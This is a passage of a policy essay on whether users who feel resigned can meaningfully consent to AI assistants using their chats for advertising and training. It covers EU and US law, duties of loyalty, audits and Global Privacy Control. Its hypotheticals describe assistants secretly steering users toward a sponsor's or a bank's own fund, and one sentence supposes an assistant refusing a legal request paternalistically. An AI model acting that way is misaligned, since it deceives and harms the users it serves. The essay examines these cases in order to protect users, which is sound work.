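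This reasoning is strongest when the user understands the offer and can see that refusing works. It is weaker for training, where she can't check what happens afterwards. The objective approach also protects people who rely on an agreement in good faith. But a company can't so easily claim it took its users' clicks as approval if it knows from surveys that many of them object and have given up.

Treating every click as real consent also ignores how much effort companies demand in total. In *Consent Burden*, Corren proposes that regulators count the burden of consent on individuals when they design rules, as they routinely count the burden of regulation on firms. A user might reasonably be held responsible for answering one clear question, but not for 1,200 notices.

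### Are notices useless if consent fails?

Susser (2019) argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that a notice can help even if nobody treats it as permission, so he thinks critics are wrong to reject notices and consent together, as they often do. He agrees with them that consent mostly fails and that the law should ban harmful practices directly.

Some of the benefits go to users. Someone who learns that staff may read her chats can leave out her employer's name, even if she has no setting to stop staff from reading them. Susser also mentions obfuscation, or feeding a company misleading data, which 13 of the participants in the Chinese study tried to do. People can also learn from notices that they have other rights, such as a right to challenge an automated decision.

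Other benefits don't depend on users reading anything. Privacy groups and regulators can study notices that ordinary people ignore. EPIC could criticise Meta's use of chats for advertising because Meta had announced it, and Christakis compared five chatbots entirely from public documents and screens. Writing a notice can also change a company's behaviour. Susser cites Peter Swire's research on a 1999 American law that made financial institutions describe their data practices. Many investigated how they shared data, often for the first time, and many decided to change practices they discovered.

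These benefits probably depend on people being able to punish a company for what it reveals. Susser also warns that a company can use a notice to shift responsibility to users. Christakis similarly objects to warning chatbot users not to share sensitive information while the product keeps encouraging them to share it.

### What "freely given" means in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, and people can withdraw consent later. So a company that relied on consent to train on European users' chats could not get that consent through a toggle that was already on, like the one in Claude's 2025 window.

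But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using data. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the user's interests. In Europe, OpenAI relies on this ground for generic ads. Cornelißen reports that it also does so to measure how ads perform and to share the results with advertisers. A strict definition of consent doesn't protect people from uses that rely on another ground.

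The hardest disputes concern services that make users either accept personalised advertising or pay. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled in a case between Meta and the German competition authority that users who refuse certain uses of their data must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Later that year, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between personalised ads and a subscription that cost about €10 a month on the web.

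The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg regulators then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data regulators, when such a choice is valid. In *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), it concluded that large online platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options. It told companies to assess several things:

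- **Detriment.** A fee must not be so high that people can't really refuse, and losing access can itself be a harm if the service is important to their social or working lives.
- **Power.** A dominant company, or one that people can't easily leave, has more difficulty showing that they agreed freely.
- **Conditionality.** A company should not require consent to data use that the service doesn't need, unless it offers an equivalent alternative.
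- **Granularity.** People should be able to accept one purpose and refuse another.

The EDPB also recommended that companies consider offering a third, free option with ads that use less personal data or none. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, the board's chair said that most users who face the choice consent in order to use the service and "do not understand the full implications". If so, these users are both uninformed and under pressure when they agree.

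Advertisers objected to the opinion. Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) accuses the board of using a non-binding opinion to impose new restrictions, with unusual haste and without consulting those affected. The trade body also notes that Hamburg's data commissioner publicly distanced himself from the opinion, although his office was one of the three that requested it.

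The judges expressly allowed a fee, so the industry has a reasonable point that charging one can hardly be forbidden. But they allowed only an appropriate fee where one is necessary, and the EDPB replies that offering a paid version addresses only conditionality. A user who can't afford to pay still hasn't agreed freely. The board worries that privacy will otherwise become something people have to buy.

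The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million because the company had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. The decision covered the period until November 2024, when Meta introduced a free version with less personalised ads. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would give Europeans a clearer choice between full and more limited personalisation. The dispute led to another free option, which helps people who would never have paid.

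In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB also published draft guidelines on how the two laws fit together. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that gatekeepers would need specific, separate consent to combine a person's data across services, including for AI training, and could not rely on legitimate interests instead. The draft would also restrict repeated requests, which should help people worn down by earlier prompts. The EDPB promised broader guidelines on paying or consenting, but in spring 2026 its *Consent* page still listed nothing on the subject more recent than the 2024 opinion.

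### Ads, fees and fewer features

ChatGPT would probably count as a large online platform. Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models* explains that the term can include companies outside the EU's official lists of very large platforms and gatekeepers. The table applies the board's reasoning to three real offers and an invented one. No regulator has made these assessments, and the opinion covers only behavioural advertising, so applying it to training is an analogy.

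| Offer | What refusing costs | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Europe: personalised ads | Nothing, but generic ads remain | Fairly strong, since there is a free alternative |
| ChatGPT in Europe: any ads | Money, or extra limits on free use | Depends on how severe the limits are |
| Gemini: training on chats | Long-term chat history | Weak, if Google relied on consent |
| Invented assistant: ads based on all past chats, or €10 a month | €10 a month | Usually invalid for a large platform |

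Gemini's offer looks weak under the board's test of equivalence, which requires an alternative version to differ only as far as it must without the data use. Google does not need to train on chats to store them for the user, and ChatGPT keeps a user's history when training is off. Taking chat history away from Gemini users who refuse training therefore looks more like a penalty than a technical consequence.

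OpenAI's generic ads are a harder case. They use the current chat instead of a profile built over time, which is closer to the less intrusive advertising that the board recommends. But a chat can reveal much more than the web page beside a normal contextual ad, and Christakis argues that it also reveals much more about a person's life than a search query, which reveals only a topic.

These rules mostly concern the offer, which is what matters for users who gave up because earlier offers were bad. They do less for someone who gets a fair offer but wrongly assumes that refusing will make no difference. The requirement that consent be informed may help that person, because the EDPB expects companies to make the consequences of each choice clear, which should include what happens when a user refuses.

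### When influence itself is illegal

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, but an assistant can steer people without any. The EU's AI Act deals with some of this steering in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. A practice is illegal under this rule only if it meets four conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
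3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes many cases. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a persuasive chatbot more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but ending up with a different popular thriller is hardly significant harm. The fund experiment comes closer to significant harm. An investor who put the full allowance into the worse fund lost about 2%, which is trivial on €100 but would be €4,000 on retirement savings of €200,000.

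Recital 29, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the rule, is especially relevant to resignation because it covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, as well as ones they don't notice. A company therefore can't assume that a warning makes manipulation legal. In the dice experiments by Sah and colleagues, people who knew about the adviser's interest followed bad advice more often. An assistant that created similar pressure might fall under the rule if the harm were large enough.

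However, believing that resistance is pointless is different from being unable to resist. Someone who could easily ignore a recommendation but no longer bothers would have trouble showing that the technique overpowered her. Under the recital, common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so an ordinary labelled ad beside an answer is very unlikely to be illegal.

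Article 50 contains the Act's disclosure duties, which lawmakers set to start on August 2, 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Users of the technology must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose when they use AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. None of these duties would require anyone to tell a shopper that a mattress company had paid for an answer.

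### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend both laws. It would give providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content. The Commission did not propose a similar delay for the requirement to tell people they are talking to an AI.

The proposed changes to the GDPR could affect resigned users in opposite ways. Websites that ask to store or read data on a person's device would have to let them refuse with a single click, and wait at least six months before asking again. Both changes would make refusing easier. But the package would also confirm that companies can often rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, though people would have a right to object. Users who don't want their data used would then have to act, which resigned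 people tend not to do. The EDPB's *GDPR* page lists a joint opinion from February 2026 in which the board and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simplification but raised key concerns.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act and consulted the public on it in 2025. The Act's subjects include manipulative design and unfair personalisation. Such rules could protect people from a misleading screen without anyone having to decide whether they had consented.

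### The American approach

American law more often treats inaction as agreement. Under "notice and choice", a company publishes its practices, and users who neither opt out nor leave count as having accepted them. A resigned user who does nothing therefore legally consents, even if she would have refused had she thought refusing would work.

Susser traces the approach to a broader set of principles that a US government committee drew up in 1973, which included limits on using information for new purposes and a duty to keep it reliable. By 2000, the version that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommended to businesses had dropped those two concerns and dealt almost entirely with procedures such as notice and choice. A 1999 law required banks to let customers opt out of some data sharing. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% had done so, but few people would conclude that the other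 99.5% approved.

The FTC enforces privacy notices mainly through its power against deceptive practices. If OpenAI promised that advertisers would never see users' chats and then handed them over, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. If OpenAI had clearly disclosed the practice in advance, it would have broken no promise. Disclosure does not excuse every practice, though, because the FTC can also act against unfair practices and some states require express consent for particular kinds of data.

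Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that American scholars are abandoning notice and choice "in droves" because it does little to protect privacy. He endorses a proposal by the former FTC chair Lina Khan and two colleagues to move beyond it. Deception law would still be useful in such a system because it gives companies a reason to honour the opt-outs they offer. Users who doubt a company's good intentions may still expect it to honour an opt-out because it fears the FTC.

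## What can protect users who take no action?

Rules that bind the company can give some protection to users who never open a settings menu. A law could require private settings by default, prevent advertising money from influencing an assistant's answers, require the company to put users' interests first, or limit how far the company may steer them. Users would not have to notice or understand anything, but someone else would have to check that the company complied. For most of these protections, checking compliance is the hardest part.

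### Protective defaults

Under a protective default, a company would not train on a user's chats or use them to build an advertising profile unless the user asked it to. The large assistants now train on chats unless the user opts out. Experiments on cookie banners suggest that most people leave settings as they find them, so a protective default would probably keep most people's chats out of training, whether they were resigned to the practice or had never heard of it.

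A protective default would protect a resigned user less well if the company kept asking her to change it, because she tends to click "accept" on pop-ups. If, for illustration, she has a 10% chance of accepting each request just to get rid of it, the chance that she accepts at least once within a year is about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) with monthly requests and 19% with one request every six months.

A protective default therefore needs a rule about whether and how the company may ask users to change it. The strictest rule would let users turn training on in the settings but forbid the company to prompt them. The company would then lose data from people who would gladly share it but never think to change the setting. It would lose less of this data if it could ask once, with two equal buttons, as Apple's prompt does. Many resigned people seem to have refused when Apple asked them.

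Exceptions can also weaken a default. Someone who has turned training off may still give the company a whole conversation by rating one answer. To prevent this, the company could record the rating without keeping the text, or ask separately for permission to use the text.

### Keeping less data

Data minimisation means collecting only the data a service needs and deleting it when the need ends. Richards and Hartzog argue for it in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) on the grounds that "data that does not exist cannot form the basis of self-dealing activity". A company that deletes chats after 30 days holds about a month of a daily user's conversations, while one that keeps them for five years can hold about 60 times as many. Short retention also protects users from later policy changes, since the company can't apply new terms to chats it no longer has.

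Deleting a user's data does not undo training already done on it, and users can't see whether a company has kept copies. An auditor with access to the company's servers and backups could find out.

An assistant that runs entirely on the user's phone can avoid much of this problem, because their chats don't have to reach the company. Researchers can partly check this from outside by monitoring what the phone sends, as Kollnig and colleagues did with iPhone apps. The drawback is lower quality, because phones can't run the largest models. If the assistant passes harder questions to a server, those questions lose this protection.

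An assistant that keeps less data can still steer its users. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the American campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, points out that an AI system can work out during a conversation what will influence a person, use that information and then discard it. Privacy laws that govern stored records may not cover this. Kopp writes about advertising to children, but the point applies to adults too. An assistant on someone's phone could praise a sponsor's mattress without sending any of the conversation to anyone.

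### Keeping advertising out of the answers

Some companies, including OpenAI, promise to keep advertising and answers apart. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also promises not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the official positions of several companies in May 2026.

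| Service | Where ads appear | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | Ads do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers | An "ad voice" explains how an ad relates to the chat |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the summary | Ads come from its existing auctions |
| Perplexity | No paid placement among its product listings | Advertisers can't pay to appear in related products |
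| Claude | Nowhere | Advertisers do not influence answers, and Claude does not insert unrequested third-party products |

These are companies' descriptions of their own products. In Kopp's count from June 2026, seven of the nine companies surveyed were using AI chat for advertising or were likely to be. This doesn't contradict the table, because the count includes companies that use chats to target ads elsewhere.

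An ad-free promise is easier to check than a promise to keep ads separate from answers. Anyone can see whether an ad appears beside an answer, but nobody can tell from a single answer whether advertising influenced it. An ad-free company also has no advertisers to please, though it may have other interests. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer can have a conflict of interest whenever it tunes an assistant to improve engagement, retention or satisfaction. Anthropic's pledge, as Qiu and Mei describe it, covers advertisers and third-party products, so it might not stop Claude from recommending Anthropic's own paid plans.

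Separation can also fail without any advertiser buying an answer. Suppose engineers test two versions of an assistant and keep the one that brings in more advertising revenue. That version may earn more because it turns more conversations toward shopping. Advertising would then have changed the answers, even though every ad still appeared in its own labelled box.

OpenAI says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue, but its financial incentive to do otherwise is growing. By August 2026 it had added tools that it says help advertisers "optimize toward their business goals", including software that tracks what people do after seeing an ad. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* reported that OpenAI's ad revenue had grown by more than 25% since the start of that month. A firmer separation would bar the people who train and select models from using any advertising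 results. An auditor could check this by looking at which figures they used.

### What would an auditor need to see?

Qiu and Mei offer a precise way to define commercial influence. Let *x* be a product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the context, such as her question. Let *π* be whatever the company or an advertiser has done to promote the product. The influence is

P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

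The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or the user selects it, with the promotion in place. The second is the same probability without the promotion. "Do" means that the tester switches the promotion on or off and changes nothing else. If an assistant names a mattress brand in 30% of its answers with the advertising system on and 20% with it off, the influence is 10 percentage points.

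An auditor could measure even small effects this way, because asking a machine the same question thousands of times is cheap. If the shares were 21% and 20%, the difference would be statistically significant with about 12,500 answers from each version.

The main obstacle is access, since an outside auditor can't switch off a company's advertising system. The auditor would need the assistant with and without advertising, its hidden instructions, the rules it uses to select sources, and a record of who paid for what. The payment records matter because a brand may appear often for reasons other than payment. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid promotion from a platform favouring its own products, and from outsiders planting persuasive text for the assistant to find. They suggest disclosure for the first, competition law for the second and better security for the third.

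The auditor should also test the product people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, notes that most earlier work relied on the interface for developers and on questions written by researchers. A company might show ads only in its consumer app, or give the assistant different instructions there. Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts would make it harder for a company to treat the auditor differently from other users.

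The method also has to be public in detail. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, it found three implementation errors that the original written description had not ruled out. So two auditors could follow the same instructions and get different results without either noticing a mistake.

Even a perfect comparison would only measure what advertising adds. The version without ads may still favour famous brands.

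### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would cover more than advertising. It comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as doctors and lawyers who must put someone else's interests before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online services as "information fiduciaries", businesses that take on "special duties with respect to the information" they obtain through a relationship (quoted in Haupt, 2020, *Platforms as Trustees*). One of his aims was to protect privacy in a way compatible with America's constitutional protection of free speech (Balkin, 2015, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*).

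Richards and Hartzog's version of the duty of loyalty would bar a company from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. The duty would extend only as far as the trust people place in the service, so a dating app would have to look after users' interests in choosing a partner but not their dental health. Courts could also presume that certain practices were disloyal unless the company justified them.

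For a resigned user, the most important feature of a duty of loyalty is that she could not sign it away. In a letter to the US Senate about language models, Hartzog (2023) wrote that under such a duty people are protected "regardless of what they choose". The duty would still apply if she clicked "accept" on terms that let the company act against her.

However, the theory fits resignation awkwardly, because Richards and Hartzog would apply the duty where a company invites trust and people give it, and many resigned users distrust the company. Richards and Hartzog respond that people can show trust through their conduct, including by going along with a service's terms. Lange focuses more on what the developer does. In Lange's view, a company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user has undertaken to act for her, and she can reasonably rely on that.

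According to Lange, companions and advisers meet the test most clearly, but a general assistant also meets it if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal details. A tool used for a single session might not. Lange also leaves open who would owe the duty when people run a freely available model on their own computers. Someone who did this to protect her data might therefore lose the protection of the duty of loyalty.

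A fiduciary duty for AI assistants remains mostly a proposal. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) states that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, so an assistant could put an advertiser's interests ahead of the user's without the user knowing. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and argued that the idea's value lay in being a model for new laws.

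### Can a company serve users and advertisers?

In *Symposium*, the best-known critics, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, summarise their case against applying the idea to Facebook. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. The company also has little reason to put users first, since only advertisers pay it. A duty that left this business model in place would present a "false portrait" of the company as a caretaker, and could take political energy away from stronger reforms.

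In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that the legal conflict does not exist. Company directors must pursue profit within the law, and face liability if they knowingly make the company break it. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, its directors would have to ensure that it was. The investment bank Goldman Sachs managed more than $1 trillion for customers to whom it owed fiduciary duties, while its directors also owed duties to shareholders. Richards and Hartzog make a similar point about the minimum wage, which costs shareholders money without giving directors conflicting duties.

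Tuch seems right about the law, but finance is a less reassuring example when it comes to incentives. Tuch quotes a Morgan Stanley executive as saying, "We are all totally conflicted—get used to it." Finance shows that lawmakers can require loyalty from a conflicted business, but not that clients then get loyal advice. Tuch proposes raising the penalties for disloyalty or the chance of catching it, which again depends on audits.

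The other difficulty is that clients in most fiduciary relationships can consent to a conflict of interest, as Tuch notes. If that exception applied to AI assistants, companies would add the consent to their terms and resigned users would accept it. Without the exception, as in Richards and Hartzog's version, the duty is much stricter and some companies would have to change how they make money. Richards and Hartzog accept this. They would allow targeted ads that really serve users and be content to see other kinds disappear.

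Both sides think that advertising based on surveillance conflicts with users' interests. They disagree mainly about whether a loyalty law would change that business or excuse it, which would depend on how strict the law was.

Some of Khan and Pozen's objections apply less to AI assistants than to Facebook. They point out that Facebook supplies a network, not individual judgement like a doctor's, but people do ask assistants for individual advice. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, so it has a reason to please at least some of its users. Its free users are closer to Facebook's, since advertisers pay instead.

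### An assistant that sells its owner's fund

The two funds in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues illustrate what loyalty might require. Suppose a bank's assistant advises a customer who plans to invest 100 units in each period. Fund B would leave her about 2% better off, but the bank earns more from fund A and has secretly instructed the assistant to recommend it. In the experiment, disclosing a bank's interest made almost no difference, so a notice is unlikely to help her.

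*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that secret instructions like these could breach an agent's duty of loyalty if they conflict with what the user wants. Under the law of agency, the user would count as harmed just by losing part of the benefit of the agent's work. Europe's ban on manipulative AI, by contrast, might not cover a loss this small.

The wording of a loyalty law could decide the case. The Data Care Act, a bill in the US Senate in 2019, would have restricted disloyal uses of data that identifies a person. It might not have applied to an assistant that recommended fund A to everyone, because the bias would not depend on anything about the customer. Hartzog prefers the wording of a 2023 bill, which also covers designing technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests" of its users. This wording would cover the bank's instructions, although a court might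 have to decide whether a 2% loss was substantial.

Lange draws on an existing rule that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest, neutralise it or cease to act. The bank could eliminate the conflict by earning the same from both funds. It could neutralise it by having the assistant compare total costs with a formula that an independent body had approved. Otherwise, the assistant would have to stop recommending funds. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would also accept adequate disclosure, which looks like the weakest option given the experiments on advisers and chatbots.

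An auditor could change which fund earns the bank more while keeping the customer's details the same. Fund A is better for people who invest smaller amounts, so a loyal assistant would recommend it to someone investing 50 units and fund B to someone investing 100, whichever fund was more profitable for the bank. Banning the bank from recommending its most profitable fund would be too crude, because that fund is sometimes the better one for the customer.

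This test would not show whether a rival bank sold something better than either. If a rival did, what the bank owes the customer probably depends on what she asked. A customer who asks which of the bank's funds suits her entrusts it with less than one who asks where to put her savings.

### Testing the assistant instead of warning the user

Changing the bank's profits and comparing recommendations shows what the assistant says, but not how much it influences people's choices. Researchers could measure that influence by randomly assigning people to the commercial version or a neutral one and comparing what they choose. A regulator could then limit the difference and require the company to change or withdraw any version that exceeded the limit.

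The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues was already a test of this kind, and its persuasive chatbot would fail under any sensible limit. It also detected steering that labels missed, because it measured the result of the steering rather than the method.

Passing requires a fairly large test. If people chose promoted products about 25% of the time with either version, researchers would need about 580 people in each group to rule out an effect of five percentage points. That is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but outside researchers would have to recruit and pay participants.

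An assistant's average effect can be small even when it seriously harms some users. If it raised the chance of a bad purchase by 50 points for the most vulnerable tenth of users and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be only five points. Regulators would need separate limits for groups such as teenagers or people in debt, and larger samples to check whether assistants stay within them.

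A test in a single session would also miss slow changes. Qiu and Mei describe four levels of commercial influence: mentioning a product, changing how an answer frames a subject, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over time. They find that companies and researchers concentrate on product mentions, which are the easiest to observe. An assistant could pass every shopping test and still, over a year, teach someone to want more expensive things. Researchers would have to follow users for months to detect this, and other influences on the users' tastes would make the results less clear.

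### Which influence is legitimate?

A limit on all influence would forbid good advice, such as a chatbot's arguments for the better fund in the fund experiment, so the limit should apply only to influence that benefits the company or a sponsor and harms the user. Researchers can calculate which fund is better, but many other questions have no agreed answer.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for political questions. It compares AI conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about politics may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind, even though the polls do not establish which opinion is correct.

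The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed proposals from the polls, such as tax reform or rules for chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade participants. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who had them said the chatbot had changed their views.

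Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for the general political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the questions about AI (*p* = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, which weakens the contrast because a similar association would have been harder to detect.

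Deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. The spread of opinions shrank in the polls and grew after the AI conversations, though the growth was not significantly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

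People rated GPT-5 below most of the other models on qualities such as being compelling and enjoyable, yet all six models changed opinions by similar amounts. Users' impressions of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on them, which is a reason to test the system itself.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to match the polls. A chatbot could match a poll's average by manipulating people, or differ from it because it gave them better information. Their data also come only from the United States, and polls go out of date. They recommend investigating each large difference, and consider those that benefit the model's developer especially worrying. Half of the benchmark's 12 topics concerned chatbots, a subject on which AI companies have something to gain.

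A similar standard for shopping might compare an assistant's users with people who had time, full information and independent advice. If its users bought many more of a sponsor's products than the informed group did, the company would have to explain why.

### Paternalism and cost

Critics can object that these rules treat adults like children. Richards and Hartzog invite this objection by comparing loyalty to users with a trustee's duty to a young person, who may want to spend the trust's money on sports cars. They reject a simple duty to follow users' instructions because companies can manufacture agreement. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* adds that a loyal assistant might sometimes refuse a request. The objection would be fair if an assistant declined to discuss a risky but legal investment, supposedly for the user's own good.

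A rule against conflicts of interest restricts the company rather than the user, so the bank's customer could still buy fund A after honest advice. Protective defaults also leave her free to turn on training or personalised ads. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which an overwhelming majority of Facebook users did not want personalised ads, so a default that turns them off would give most people what they want and is hard to call paternalistic.

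The risk to free access is a more serious objection. OpenAI says ads help it offer ChatGPT free or cheaply, and many people could not easily afford even the Go plan, which cost $8 a month in the United States when it launched there. If generic ads earn much less than personalised ones, a company may cut its free service or raise its prices. But OpenAI launched its ads in Europe with generic ads only, so it evidently thought they were worth running. It may have been counting on personalised ads later, so this is only weak evidence that generic ads could pay for the service permanently.

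Useful personalisation need not decline as much. An assistant can remember that someone is allergic to nuts when it suggests recipes, while the company keeps that fact out of its advertising system. It is harder to limit training without affecting quality, because a company with fewer chats to learn from may improve its models more slowly for everyone. Companies could replace some of the missing chats by paying volunteers for their conversations.

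Lawmakers can also reduce the costs by reserving the strictest rules for the riskiest uses and the largest companies. Hartzog suggests restricting the use of health data more tightly for marketing than for medical research. OpenAI already says it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, so making this promise legally binding should cost it little.

A duty that users can't waive would rule out some deals that people might want, such as accepting biased advice in return for a free assistant. Companies could still offer a free assistant with ads beside honest answers, if they found it profitable.

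## Can software refuse on a user's behalf?

Software can already refuse some uses of a person's data on her behalf. Once she turns on a setting, her browser automatically sends an opt-out signal to every website she visits, but the main signal of this kind does not stop an AI company from training on her chats. Researchers have also proposed privacy agents, programs that would make more detailed choices by following her rules or predicting what she would want. Both approaches leave the choice with her but save her from repeating it.

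### How Global Privacy Control works

The main opt-out signal is Global Privacy Control (GPC). When a user turns it on, her browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request it sends to a website. The line signals that she doesn't want the site to sell her data, share it with other companies or use it to target ads elsewhere. A site must treat any value other than 1 as if the line were missing. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, a missing line can mean either that the user is happy to share her data or that she hasn't decided.

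An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because no law obliged websites to honour it. GPC's designers started from a legal right, which California's 2018 privacy law gives people, to opt out of the sale of their data. Businesses there have had to accept GPC as an opt-out since January 2021. PPC Land reports that published counts of states with such a rule range from eight to twelve, partly because some laws depend on unfinished regulations. According to Senator Wyden's office, some companies honour the signal only for visitors who appear to be in those states, and they use inaccurate databases to guess visitors' locations.

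Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo's browser send the opt-out signal, but Chrome, Safari and Edge have had no built-in setting for it. Mahoney (2026), in *California's Opt Me Out Act*, explains that every browser must offer one by January 1, 2027. The law doesn't require browsers to turn the setting on, so many people who would refuse if asked may never find it, as with the old tracking setting on iPhones.

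People who find the Global Privacy Control (GPC) setting can refuse a great deal with little effort. *WG New Spec* (2026), a review of GPC by the web standards organisation W3C, cites Amazon's figure of about 349.5 million opt-out requests received in 2025. Most came from visits with GPC already on. The figure counts requests, so it doesn't show how many people made them.

### Do websites honour the signal?

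Many websites do not honour Global Privacy Control. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked 11,708 sites for the codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used such codes. Of those, the share that recorded the opt-out in every code they used was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

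In March 2026 the privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian internet address and found that 55% set advertising cookies despite the signal. The audit found that Google continued to track visitors in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50% (The Markup, *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*, 2026).

Both studies suggest roughly 45% of sites comply, but they measured different things. A site can record an opt-out and still pass on data, so Hausladen and colleagues may have overestimated compliance. WebXray may have underestimated it, because a cookie can have other uses. Microsoft says some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes, and Google says the audit is based on a misunderstanding of its products. Google's documentation says it switches to non-personalised ads when it receives the signal, which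 it could do even if a cookie is present.

The signal can be worth using even at this rate. A single refusal costing $5 would still remove $45 of harm if 45% of the 50 services in the earlier example honoured it.

Regulators have begun to punish violations. The health website Healthline paid California $1.55 million in 2025 after investigators opted out in three ways, including GPC, and the site still set 118 advertising cookies. Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to show visitors that they have processed the signal. This could help people who doubt that refusing works, although they still have to take the company's word for it. Grigsby (2026) also complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners confirm the opt-out in a very confusing way.

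The European Commission proposed making such signals binding as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents national governments, dropped the idea in June 2026, but the European Parliament could still revive it.

### Does any signal reach AI assistants?

GPC reaches ChatGPT's website but has little effect there. OpenAI shares limited data (its example is whether someone has signed up for the free plan) with marketing partners to advertise its own products on other sites. Under its privacy policy, which PPC Land quotes, users can opt out of this sharing through GPC. They control the ads inside ChatGPT through their account settings instead.

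Global Privacy Control (GPC) does not cover how a company itself uses data from its own product, so it can't stop an AI company from training on chats, remembering them or using them to choose ads in the same assistant. Mobile apps have no equivalent signal.

California's browser rule probably won't change this. The law, as published on GovBuddy, defines a browser as software people use to "locate, access, and navigate internet websites", which seems to exclude an ordinary chat app.

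Developers could create a separate signal for refusing AI training. W3C reviewers regretted that Global Privacy Control's designers had left no room for other kinds of refusal, but noted that a similar second signal was possible. The failure of Do Not Track suggests that such a signal would achieve little unless the law required AI companies to honour it.

### Three proposals for finer control

Global Privacy Control doesn't let users express a preference such as allowing an assistant to use health information to answer medical questions but not to recommend products. Meng and colleagues interviewed smartphone users who had largely given up on managing permissions, then proposed three tools that could let users express such preferences.

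One proposal is a ledger that shows which data support an inference. Apps and AI services would declare what they were trying to infer, from which data and for whom, and how long they would keep the result. The phone would also record any access to sensors or accounts that it could detect. A user might see that an answer used her health history to infer when she takes her medication. She could then switch off that source and ask again.

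The researchers also propose separate memories for separate contexts, such as work, health and leisure. Each context would have its own storage and identifiers, and an app working in one could not read another's memory by default. The user could allow a narrow, temporary exception, such as sharing one free slot in her work calendar so that an assistant could book a doctor's appointment.

The third proposal is a policy agent, which would check the user's rules before data moved between contexts. It would run on the user's device where possible, show the user any unusual requests and keep a log.

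Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether numb feet could be a sign of diabetes, and a week later asks it to recommend running shoes. If it has one shared memory, her health question could affect which shoes it recommends or which ads she sees. With the three tools, the process might go as follows:

1. She sets a rule once that health information stays out of shopping.
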